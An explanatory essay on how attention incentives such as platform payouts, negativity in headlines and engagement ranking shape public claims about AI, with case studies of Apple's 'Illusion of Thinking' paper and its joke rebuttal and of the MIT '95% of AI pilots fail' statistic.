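# How Attention Incentives Shape Public Criticism and Promotion of AI Claims

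## How attention pays, and what experiments show it rewards

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) takes place on social media and in newsletters, videos and the news. Some participants think that companies oversell the technology and that it will disappoint. Others expect it to remake the economy within a few years, and others warn of extinction risk, the possibility that AI systems kill all or nearly all people. Academics, journalists, executives, investors and campaigners make these claims, and nearly all of them gain when more people notice what they say. An attention incentive is a reward in money, status or influence that grows with the number of people who notice a claim.

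Each camp accuses the others of chasing that reward. Sceptics call optimistic claims hype, meaning that they overstate what an AI system does or will do, and enthusiasts reply that doubt attracts just as much attention. People who warn about AI are accused of criti-hype, meaning criticism that takes a technology's advertised power for granted and so adds to the hype. These accusations do little to settle who is right, because a person can earn money from a claim and believe it, and the claim can be true. Attention incentives affect which claims reach many people and how they are worded, and social scientists have measured parts of this effect.

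### Who earns from attention

In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon explained why attention is scarce (long extracts are reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2015). He compared information to rabbits. Just as many rabbits make lettuce scarce, information uses up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that the recipient bears most of the cost. When he asked friends to work out the full cost of their *New York Times*, including the time spent reading it, they were usually alarmed, but not enough to cancel. The same applies to posts about AI. Another post takes its author little effort, but readers have no more time than before, so authors compete for it.

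Winning readers brings in money in several ways, which reward somewhat different things. Advertisers pay a website for page views, whether or not the reader agrees with the page or finishes it. Subscribers pay every month, so a newsletter writer needs far fewer readers but has to keep them. A writer with 2,000 subscribers at $10 a month takes in $240,000 a year before fees, and losing 300 of them would cut that by $36,000. Sponsors pay a creator for a mention, at a price that depends on the audience's size and who is in it.

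Platforms also pay creators directly. X, formerly Twitter, changed its payment terms twice in 2026. In January it more than doubled the pool of money it shared with creators and tied their pay to how often its paying subscribers saw their posts, according to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026). In August it announced that it would close that scheme after 7 September, according to Moon (2026) in *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*. The replacement, described in X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, requires applicants to have a paid subscription, at least 500 verified followers, and at least 500,000 impressions (displays of a post) from verified users in the main feed over the past 90 days. The old scheme required 5 million impressions in three months but did not limit them to verified users, according to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*.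 X pays every two weeks, with a minimum of $30. In November it added cash bonuses for invited users who post videos, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X launches new bonus program for video creators*.

X's payment terms cover content as well as numbers. X counts commentary on the news as original work, but it does not pay for copied posts, disinformation, or any post with a Community Note rated helpful. Other users write and rate these corrections. In principle, a false claim about AI earns its author nothing if someone catches it.

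X's rules also show how little a view means. When a post about AI goes viral, people quote its view count, which is the number of times the platform displayed it. That includes displays to people who scrolled past and repeat displays to the same person. To calculate payments, X counts only one impression per account, and only when the account belongs to a paying subscriber and at least half of the post is visible in the main feed. Even this stricter count doesn't measure whether anyone read the post. Reach, the number of people who saw a claim, is usually estimated from the looser count.

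YouTube, by contrast, gives weight to viewing time. It says that from 1 February 2027, new creators will need 1,000 subscribers, plus either 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million views of short videos in 90 days, to get a share of advertising revenue. Creators already in the programme are exempt. A creator can therefore qualify with a video that a small audience watches for an hour, whereas X does not pay more for a single post when a reader spends longer on it.

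Attention also brings rewards that don't come from platforms. A striking claim can win citations or a job offer for a researcher, donations for a campaign group, or investors for a founder. In *Why Polarity Pays*, an essay for the technology newsletter publisher Every, Evan Armstrong argues that these indirect rewards pull technology writers towards optimism, while advertising pulls them away from it. He distinguishes writers who seek "scale", meaning a mass audience, which prefers scandal to progress, from those who seek "sway" with perhaps 100,000 founders, executives and venture capitalists in the United States. Writers in the second group need the goodwill of these people, any of whom might offer early access, a stake in a company or a job. Hardly anyone can profit from a private company's failure, so careful negative analysis of private companies has no natural buyer.

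This account of a trade comes from one writer, Armstrong, who offers no data and discloses a connection to a venture firm. But it adds a point missing from the usual complaint that negativity sells. Enthusiasm can pay very well even with a small audience, and view counts don't measure that income.

### Selection, tailoring and audience capture

Rewards like these can change what the public hears about AI through selection, in which some claims spread further than others although nobody alters them. They can also lead to tailoring, in which a speaker changes a claim or its wording because of the attention they expect. Audience capture is gradual tailoring by a speaker who depends on followers or subscribers with settled views. It need not involve dishonesty, because a writer who is applauded for one kind of post and loses subscribers after another may come to believe the applauded view.

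Selection alone can distort how a debate looks, even when nobody changes what they write. In an invented example, ten commentators write about AI. Two are strongly dismissive, two are strongly enthusiastic and six are moderate. Each of the four with strong views gets 1,000,000 views, and each moderate gets 100,000. The four get 4,000,000 views in total and the six get 600,000, so 40% of the commentators get 87% of the views. Someone who knew the debate only from a feed with these proportions would reasonably conclude that hardly anyone holds a moderate opinion.

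If two of the moderates then notice the gap, harden their tone and get 1,000,000 views each, the share of views going to strong opinions rises from 87% to 94%. The two situations look almost the same from the outside, so a feed full of extreme claims is poor evidence that anyone tailored their claims to get views.

Better evidence follows individual speakers:

- If selection explains the pattern, each person's posts stay much as they were while the audience moves towards the people with strong views.
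- Tailoring would show up as a change in wording after a change in reward, for instance after someone's first viral post or after a platform raises its payments. It would also show up as a gap between venues, where a researcher's paper is cautious and the same researcher's thread about it is not. Drafts and private messages would settle more than either.
- Audience capture would look like a slow drift towards the subscribers' opinions, and a stronger one among people who live off subscriptions than among salaried colleagues who followed the same news. The comparison with colleagues matters a lot here, because AI has changed quickly and many people have had good reasons to change their minds.

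Evidence this good is rare, but Armstrong's essay contains a small piece of it. Armstrong had published a long, carefully checked review arguing against a venture capitalist's book on cryptocurrency. Another investor in the field, with fifteen times Armstrong's following on X, wrote privately, "I think you are right but I can't say so", because the investor's job depended on not saying it. A gap between private and public statements is about as direct a sign of tailoring as one can get. Here the investor stayed silent in public, which no analysis of published posts would detect. The review did not spread far, although a shorter, grumpier article on the same subject, which Armstrong calls "dumber", had done so two years earlier.

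### What people click and share

The strongest causal evidence on wording comes from Upworthy, a website that built a huge readership on clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for one story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines, more than 205 million displays and about 2.8 million clicks. Because each trial used a single story, the design separates the appeal of the wording from that of the news.

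The researchers counted headline words that a standard dictionary lists as negative (most commonly "wrong", "bad" and "awful") or positive. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one additional negative word raises it to roughly 1.42%, or about three more clicks for every 10,000 displays. An individual reader wouldn't notice the difference, but Upworthy commonly asked its editors for 25 candidate headlines per story, and someone who picks among them by click rate will tend to choose more negative ones, even without intending to.

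For warnings about AI, it matters whether a headline is frightening or just negative. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words for fear and anger would attract clicks, but an increase of one standard deviation in fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in sadness words raised the odds by 0.7%, and the result for anger was inconclusive. This evidence suggests that a frightening headline is not an especially good way to get people to open an article.

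The main result has held up well. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported a probable fault in the random assignment of 22% of the tests, most likely because a cache served one headline to everybody for a while. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two language models judge the meaning of each headline instead of counting words. Their analysis confirmed the advantage of negative headlines but found no penalty for positive ones. So the other half of the original finding, which implies that AI optimists would get more attention by sounding less positive, looks shaky.

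People click in private, but sharing a post tells others something about the person who shares it. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) studied 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. For each post, they counted words that named the author's political opponents, words that named the author's own side, and emotional words. They then estimated how each kind of word was associated with shares, controlling for the number of followers and for links, pictures and video.

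Each word about the opposing side was associated with 67% higher odds that a post would be shared. The odds were 14% higher for each negative word and 10% higher for each moral-emotional word, but 5% lower for each positive word. Words about the poster's own side made no reliable difference. The increase for words about opponents was larger in posts by politicians (99%) than in posts by news outlets (41%), and posts that mentioned opponents drew many more "angry" reactions.

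These are correlations, and the analysis cannot rule out that a post naming the other party's leader may spread because something important happened to that leader. The size of the estimate is still a useful check on the invented example. If each of the four commentators with strong views drew 67% more views than each moderate, instead of ten times as many, the four would supply 53% of all views instead of 87%. The comparison is rough, because the estimate measures shares rather than views and a single post can contain several such words. It does suggest that wording alone is unlikely to produce a tenfold gap, so fame and ranking would have to account for the rest.

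Upworthy's headline trials also provide some causal evidence that group language attracts clicks. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from the Upworthy archive and found that negative wording and references to group identity each increase clicks, and that their effects add together.

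Hostility does not always draw the most engagement, though. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement before and after the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine*, a study of pro-Ukrainian posts, found that after the invasion, expressions of solidarity with one's own side were associated with 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter. Hostility towards the other side was associated with 1% more on Facebook and no measurable difference on Twitter. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that American partisans briefly showed a similar pattern in July 2024, after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election. In ordinary weeks, hostility was the better predictor of engagement. The kind of post people reward seems to depend on how threatened their group feels.

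### What ranking adds

Most people don't see posts in the order in which others write them. Under engagement ranking, a platform gathers candidate posts for each user, predicts how likely that user is to respond to each one, and sorts the feed by the result. Engagement here means measured responses such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. In April 2023 Twitter's system used predictions of ten kinds of response, including whether the user would stay on a tweet for two minutes. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

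score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a careful post about AI has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while a provocative one has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. With weights of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the careful post scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and the provocative one scores 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58. The provocative post ranks higher although fewer than half as many people would like it, and angry critics help raise it by replying.

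Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured what such a system did on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75, which is large for this kind of research.

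Users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). This weakens the defence that a feed simply gives people what they ask for.

The comparison measures only the effect of selection, because it leaves the tweets unchanged and varies only which ones appear. Milli and colleagues point out that it may understate the total effect. If writers had already learned to produce angrier tweets because the ranking favoured them, those tweets would also be in the chronological set, so the difference between the sets would not reflect that change in writing.

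Replies may be part of the mechanism. Epstein and colleagues compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The accounts that people chose to follow matched their values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking moved up tended to conflict with them (−0.15). Users liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but they replied more often to posts they disagreed with, especially if they were Democrats. The researchers suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They have not tested that loop causally, and they have only 961 individual responses, from 149 people.

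In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking of X feeds without X's help. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as distrust of opponents or support for political violence, and marked posts that showed at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension ran for a week. In one experiment, it pushed marked posts far down the feed for a random group of participants, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra marked posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

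The first version of *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who saw less hostility felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party afterwards, on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each shift equalled roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan dislike. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

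In Piccardi and colleagues' study, political posts drew more responses than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 67% in Rathje and colleagues' data. One plausible reason for the difference is that Piccardi and colleagues observed a feed that X had already sorted by predicted engagement. A moderate post has to be unusually engaging to get into such a feed, so the moderate posts that participants saw were probably not typical. Another is that Rathje and colleagues measured total shares of posts by prominent accounts, while Piccardi and colleagues measured the reactions of individual users.

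Whether platforms benefit from hostility is also unsettled. The first version reported no significant change in time spent or in the rates of likes and reposts. In the published results, according to ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they liked a slightly higher share of what they saw. Rathje and colleagues recount a similar result reported by the *New York Times*. When Facebook tried moving down posts that users had rated "bad for the world", engagement fell, and the company did not adopt the change.

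### From politics to AI

These experiments used partisan politics or general-interest stories, nearly always in the United States, and none tested claims about AI. A dispute about whether a language model can reason may not provoke as strong a reaction as an election does. Rathje and colleagues mention some relevant exceptions. Widely shared articles about science tend to be positive, as do the articles that *New York Times* readers email to one another. Studies of how journalists and video makers cover AI are a better guide to that coverage than extrapolation from Upworthy.

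Clicking on an article also doesn't show that a person believes it, since someone may open a gloomy article about AI and disagree with it. Evidence on whether feeds change opinions is mixed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed increased engagement and shifted political opinion in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect. The results may differ because the platforms do, in which case it would be risky to generalise from any one of them to social media as a whole.

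On LinkedIn, posts that are more positive get more engagement, the reverse of the pattern on Twitter and Facebook. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, a study of 995,629 LinkedIn posts. They compared posts by the same author, so the result doesn't reflect some people attracting more attention than others. The finding fits Armstrong's idea of sway, since people on LinkedIn write in front of employers and clients. An AI enthusiast who posts on LinkedIn and a sceptic who posts on X may each be using the platform that rewards their view most.

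The same data come closer than the political experiments to showing what an author could gain by tailoring. Authors who came to rely more on AI to write their posts gained 5.6% in engagement per post between the first and second halves of the period, and authors who cut back lost 6.4%. The reason they changed is unknown, and something else may have changed at the same time. A post twice as long as an author's others drew 24% more engagement, and a post with a link drew 17% less than the same author's posts without one. A commentator on LinkedIn who links to the paper behind a claim about AI, where readers could check it, therefore probably gets fewer responses.

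## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper and the joke that answered it, June 2025

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published a paper that AI sceptics shared as proof that the newest language models cannot reason. Within days, AI enthusiasts were sharing a reply that seemed to refute the paper, but its author had written it as a joke. A patient reader can check many of the claims in both, so the case shows unusually clearly how far popularity matched quality.

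### What Apple's researchers tested

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025 they were the main reason for optimism about AI, because they scored much better than earlier models on tests of mathematics and programming. Those scores are hard to interpret, since a model's training data may have included similar questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) therefore used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time.

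The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

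The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model got 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and had to write out every move without running any code. A simulator replayed the moves, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it, which the researchers called "collapse". In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs. As they approached that point, they also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made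 hardly any difference.

The results in the middle range of difficulty don't fit the title well. If the thinking were simply an illusion, it should not help on any puzzles, yet it helped on exactly those that were hard but still solvable. The researchers also claim less in their list of limitations than in the title, describing the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

Scoring only complete solutions also makes the failure look more sudden than it may be. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, will solve 73% of five-disc puzzles (31 moves), 28% of seven-disc puzzles (127 moves), 8% of eight-disc puzzles (255 moves) and almost no ten-disc puzzles. A graph of those results would show a collapse even though the model's skill at each move never changed. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in their tests typically came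 around move 40 or 50 with eight discs and around move 100 with ten, which is about what an error rate of 1% to 2% per move would produce.

They did test a related explanation, that failures come from the randomness with which models normally pick each word. When they made R1 always choose the most likely next word, it still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. Randomness is therefore an unlikely cause, but the model could still be making mistakes at a steady rate, because the most likely word can also be wrong.

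River crossing is stronger evidence of a real weakness. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong by the fourth, though it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The researchers suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger river crossings, so the models had less to learn from. If so, these models depended heavily on familiar material, which is an important finding but narrower than the claim in the title.

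### Did the models run out of room?

The most common objection was that the models ran out of space to write the answer. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Willison (2025) described the puzzles as growing until the models "run out of output tokens". Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Apple's researchers allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models 64,000 of them per attempt.

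This is easy to check for the Tower of Hanoi. To move *n* discs, a player has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top. Each added disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The required format writes each move as three numbers with brackets and commas. Five tokens per move is a low estimate, and ten is probably closer.

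| Discs | Moves | Tokens at 5 per move | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 327,670 |

Solving 15 discs within 64,000 tokens was impossible, so failing there showed nothing about a model's reasoning. The prompt also told models to write out the full list of moves whenever they explored a solution, so a typical attempt contained the list at least twice. That makes 13 discs impossible even at five tokens per move, and 12 doubtful. But at the higher estimate of about ten tokens per move, two full lists take about 5,000 tokens for eight discs and 20,000 for ten. The objection is right about the largest puzzles, but it can't explain the collapse at eight to ten discs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs in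 a revised version.

Another objection, that some of the river crossings had no solution, was correct. The researchers used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles, which cannot get six or more pairs across. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study of the same two puzzles, confirms that the models had faced unsolvable versions. A score of zero on these was meaningless. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, though they attribute the change to a shift in the puzzle's "dynamics" and do not call the old versions impossible. The main result for this puzzle still stands, because the models were already failing at three pairs.

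Other critics accepted the results but disputed what they meant. Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reproduced some of them before writing *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. According to a summary in The Decoder, a technology news site, Chan argued that a model that cannot write out more than 32,000 moves can still write a short program that lists them at once, and saw no reason to judge a language model without the tools that ordinary chatbots already have. Chan also interpreted the models' declining effort on hard puzzles as good judgement. The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, similarly argued that companies train these models to settle for an approximate answer when a full one would take too long. That may explain why the models wrote less, but it explains their errors less well, because the researchers analysed only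 answers in the requested format, and those answers contained illegal moves early on.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably already in the training data, so it proves little when a model writes one. They compared a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The disagreement is mostly about what one wants to know. An employer deciding whether to use an AI system should test it with its tools, while a scientist studying what the model does unaided has good reason to remove them.

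The paper's best-known defender was the cognitive scientist and newsletter writer Gary Marcus. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he conceded that many people would also fail with eight discs. But conventional programs have solved the puzzle since about 1957, and he has no interest in an artificial general intelligence that does worse than those programs. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he later connected the result to research going back to 1998, which found that neural networks struggle with problems unlike those in their training data. He also cited as support a new programming benchmark on which models scored zero on the hard problems.

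Shojaee and colleagues' broader suggestion that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" has held up poorly. Later in 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the top university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. By late 2026, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. Such a system might still make a mistake somewhere in a list of 1,023 disc moves, but the mistake would be little evidence of whether it can reason.

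### From the paper to the headlines

The paper came out on the weekend before Apple's annual developer conference, where many people expected the company's AI announcements to disappoint. Siegler called the timing "a bit curious" in *Reasoning About the Reasoning of Reasoning Models*, and the Australian Computer Society also mentioned it in *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*. Apple stood to gain if people came to think that its rivals' best products were overrated. But the timing is weak evidence of a plan, because several of the same researchers had published a critical paper on mathematical reasoning in language models the year before.

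Commentators often claimed more than the findings supported. Daring Fireball's *Apple Researchers Publish Paper on the Limits of Reasoning Models* (2025) added in brackets that the models were "Not Really 'Reasoning' at All". ITPro described "a huge blow for the 'reasoning' crowd". The venture capitalist Josh Wolfe wrote on X that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" the reasoning ability of language models. Marcus repeated the compliment in a newspaper column, where he credited the paper with "all but eviscerating" the idea that these models reason reliably.

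Some outlets were more careful. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) said the models could reason "up to a point", a fair summary of the results. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models* warned that the paper had not toppled the industry, whatever the reactions suggested.

The researchers may have contributed to the exaggeration through their choice of title. A commenter on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge blamed influencers for the exaggeration but still called the title clickbait. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because the title appealed to people who already believed that language models were "over-hyped junk". The subtitle, *Understanding the Strengths and Limitations of Reasoning Models via the Lens of Problem Complexity*, describes the contents accurately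 but was unlikely to be repeated as a slogan.

There are small signs that the researchers later toned down their language. In the abstract on Apple's website, Shojaee and colleagues say their findings raise "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". The revised paper omits "crucial" and "true" but keeps the title.

### The joke

Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. On 10 June 2025 he completed *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a short comment on the Apple paper, and posted it to a public archive of research papers. The first author was "C. Opus" of Anthropic, meaning the company's model Claude Opus, which had written much of the text. In the acknowledgements, Opus and Lawsen thanked two other AI models and everyone who had spotted a missing parenthesis in an earlier draft.

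The comment contained the correct objection about the river crossings, and it had serious mistakes as well. Opus and Lawsen claimed that models had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, so that the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of moves:

tokens ≈ 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)²

Opus and Lawsen's formula gives about 325,000 tokens for eight discs, five times the limit, which would explain the collapse. But Apple's prompt asked for the full list in the final answer and whenever the model explored a solution, not at every step. Opus and Lawsen also misapplied their formula. They wrote that it allowed Claude and R1 to reach 7 or 8 discs and o3-mini to reach 8, but it actually gives 6 for Claude and R1 and 7 for o3-mini. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), gave models only 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi,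 and they never ran out.

The comment's evidence was thin elsewhere too. Opus and Lawsen said that models got zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems" but gave no example of a model recognising one. They reported "very high accuracy" when they asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, but didn't say how many times they tried. The first item in the reference list mistakenly gives the Apple paper the arXiv number of DeepSeek's report on R1.

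Plenty of people took the reply seriously. Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) said that Lawsen had unpicked Apple's claims "with the surgical precision of a tax auditor on speed". The telecoms site RCR Wireless mistakenly attributed the reply to the company Anthropic and ran the story as *Anthropic fires back*. It also described the impossible puzzle as having six people and a boat for three, when it actually has six pairs, or twelve people. The site later added a correction explaining the authorship and mentioning that Lawsen had called the exercise a joke, but left its account of the reply's arguments in place.

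Lawsen then published an explanation, part of which Kellogg (2025) copied in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*. In that passage, Lawsen describes hearing from a researcher in the field who regularly reviewed conference submissions of about the same quality. Lawsen had meant the piece as obvious satire, but it was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit", and "that's when I realised I'd messed up". The Decoder quotes Lawsen calling the experience a "first real taste of something I'd made going properly viral" and "kind of scary".

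### Why both travelled

Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw the joke or compared that number with the paper's audience. Marcus reports that about 90,000 people read one newsletter post defending Apple's researchers, but he gives no count for the joke, saying only that "zillions" reposted it. The joke reached news sites in less than a week, although Lawsen had not designed it to persuade anyone. This looks like nearly pure selection, since readers chose the joke for their own reasons.

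Both documents had a title that stated the conclusion and a famous company's name at the top, followed by technical material that most people would not check. Reading the title takes a few seconds, while finding the error in the token formula means looking up Apple's prompt in an appendix. Willison wrote openly about skimming Apple's paper, seeing "enough well-reasoned rebuttals", and deciding that it wasn't worth digging into. That is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it gives a rebuttal some influence just by existing, even among readers who haven't opened it and can't tell whether it is good or a joke.

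The spread of the joke, a defence of the models, also suggests that attention doesn't only favour doubt about AI. Enthusiasts used it much as sceptics had used the Apple paper, to show that the other side was wrong. That would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that posts about opponents get shared more, although nobody has tested whether it applies to this dispute.

A bad rebuttal can help the people it attacks. Marcus put the joke at the top of the *Five quick updates*, under the line "The most popular rebuttal was … a joke", and concluded that Apple's findings still looked basically correct. But showing that Lawsen's formula was wrong does not answer Chan's essay, which made a better case and was much harder for Marcus to rebut. Chan normally avoids commenting in public on new papers, but wrote the essay after seeing a tweet by Marcus.

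Attention did some good here too. Shojaee and colleagues added a long reply to their critics, removed the impossible river crossings and the oversized Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and ran new experiments on randomness and on following a given method. Without the public argument, the paper might well have kept its unsolvable puzzles. In October 2025, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* cited the joke as an ordinary critique of the Apple paper. It used the Tower of Hanoi partly because of the problem with river crossings that Lawsen had pointed out.

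## The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail, August 2025

Two months after the Apple paper, AI sceptics got a statistic that was even easier to repeat. On 18 August 2025, the business magazine Fortune published Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), whose headline included the claim that "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, and a pilot is a trial of a tool before wider use. Within days, people were repeating the number across LinkedIn and using it to explain a fall in technology shares. But the MIT report's own figures imply that about a quarter of the pilots succeeded, and even that estimate may rest on about ten organisations.

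### What the report measured

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) came from NANDA, a project linked to the MIT Media Lab. NANDA develops technical standards that let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, find and deal with one another. The report describes its findings as preliminary. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The only reviewer named in the report, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its four authors.

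Estrada gave larger numbers, 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and other journalists copied them. Neither figure appears in the report's description of its methods.

Challapally and colleagues define success in two ways. Next to their main chart, they count a custom tool as a success if users or executives remarked that it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. In the appendix, they count a tool as a success if it got past the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and they say they measured financial returns six months after the pilot. Since the research ended in June 2025, any pilot measured that way must have finished by the end of 2024. It is also unclear what they measured, because they describe the chart's figures as based on "individual interviews rather than official company reporting".

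### Where the 5% comes from

The chart covers general-purpose chatbots and custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a specific task. It gives the percentage of organisations that reached each stage, shown below as a number out of 100.

| Stage | Custom tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 60 | 80 |
| Ran a pilot | 20 | 50 |
| Succeeded | 5 | 40 |
| Successes as a share of pilots | 25% | 80% |

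Most of the 95 organisations without a successful custom tool had never piloted one. Forty had not looked into custom tools, another 40 had looked into them but not run a pilot, and 15 had run a pilot without success so far. The failure rate among pilots was therefore 15 out of 20, or 75%. Fortune's headline presented a share of all organisations as a share of pilots.

The confusion began in the report. In the summary, Challapally and colleagues write that 95% of organisations get "zero return", and two sentences later that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". Later they mention a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". So the 5% is first a share of organisations, then of pilots, then of tools. The chart only counts tools that people said had made a marked difference, so it doesn't support "zero return" or "millions in value".

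The corrected figure of 25% is also uncertain. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Challapally and colleagues also write that purchased tools reached deployment about 67% of the time and internally built ones about 33%. No mix of those rates can average 25%, let alone 5%, so either "deployment" means something weaker there or the numbers come from different samples.

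Chatbots did much better than custom tools. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, although only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Challapally and colleagues discount this because chatbots "primarily enhance individual productivity, not P&L [profit and loss] performance". Yet they accept a productivity gain as a success for custom tools. Regular use is hard to reconcile with 95% of organisations getting nothing, though it doesn't prove that a company benefits.

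### What the authors stood to gain

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on tools that don't retain feedback or adapt to a company's work. They recommend AI agents that do both, and they name NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which suppliers succeed. They warn that the window for acting is "rapidly closing" and advise companies to buy such systems instead of building them.

All four authors work on AI agents, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. Two are MIT researchers working on agent frameworks, one is a product manager at Microsoft and one is a startup founder. The report does not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Its 95% failure figure for the tools companies already had was part of an optimistic pitch for the next ones, but most people heard only the failure figure.

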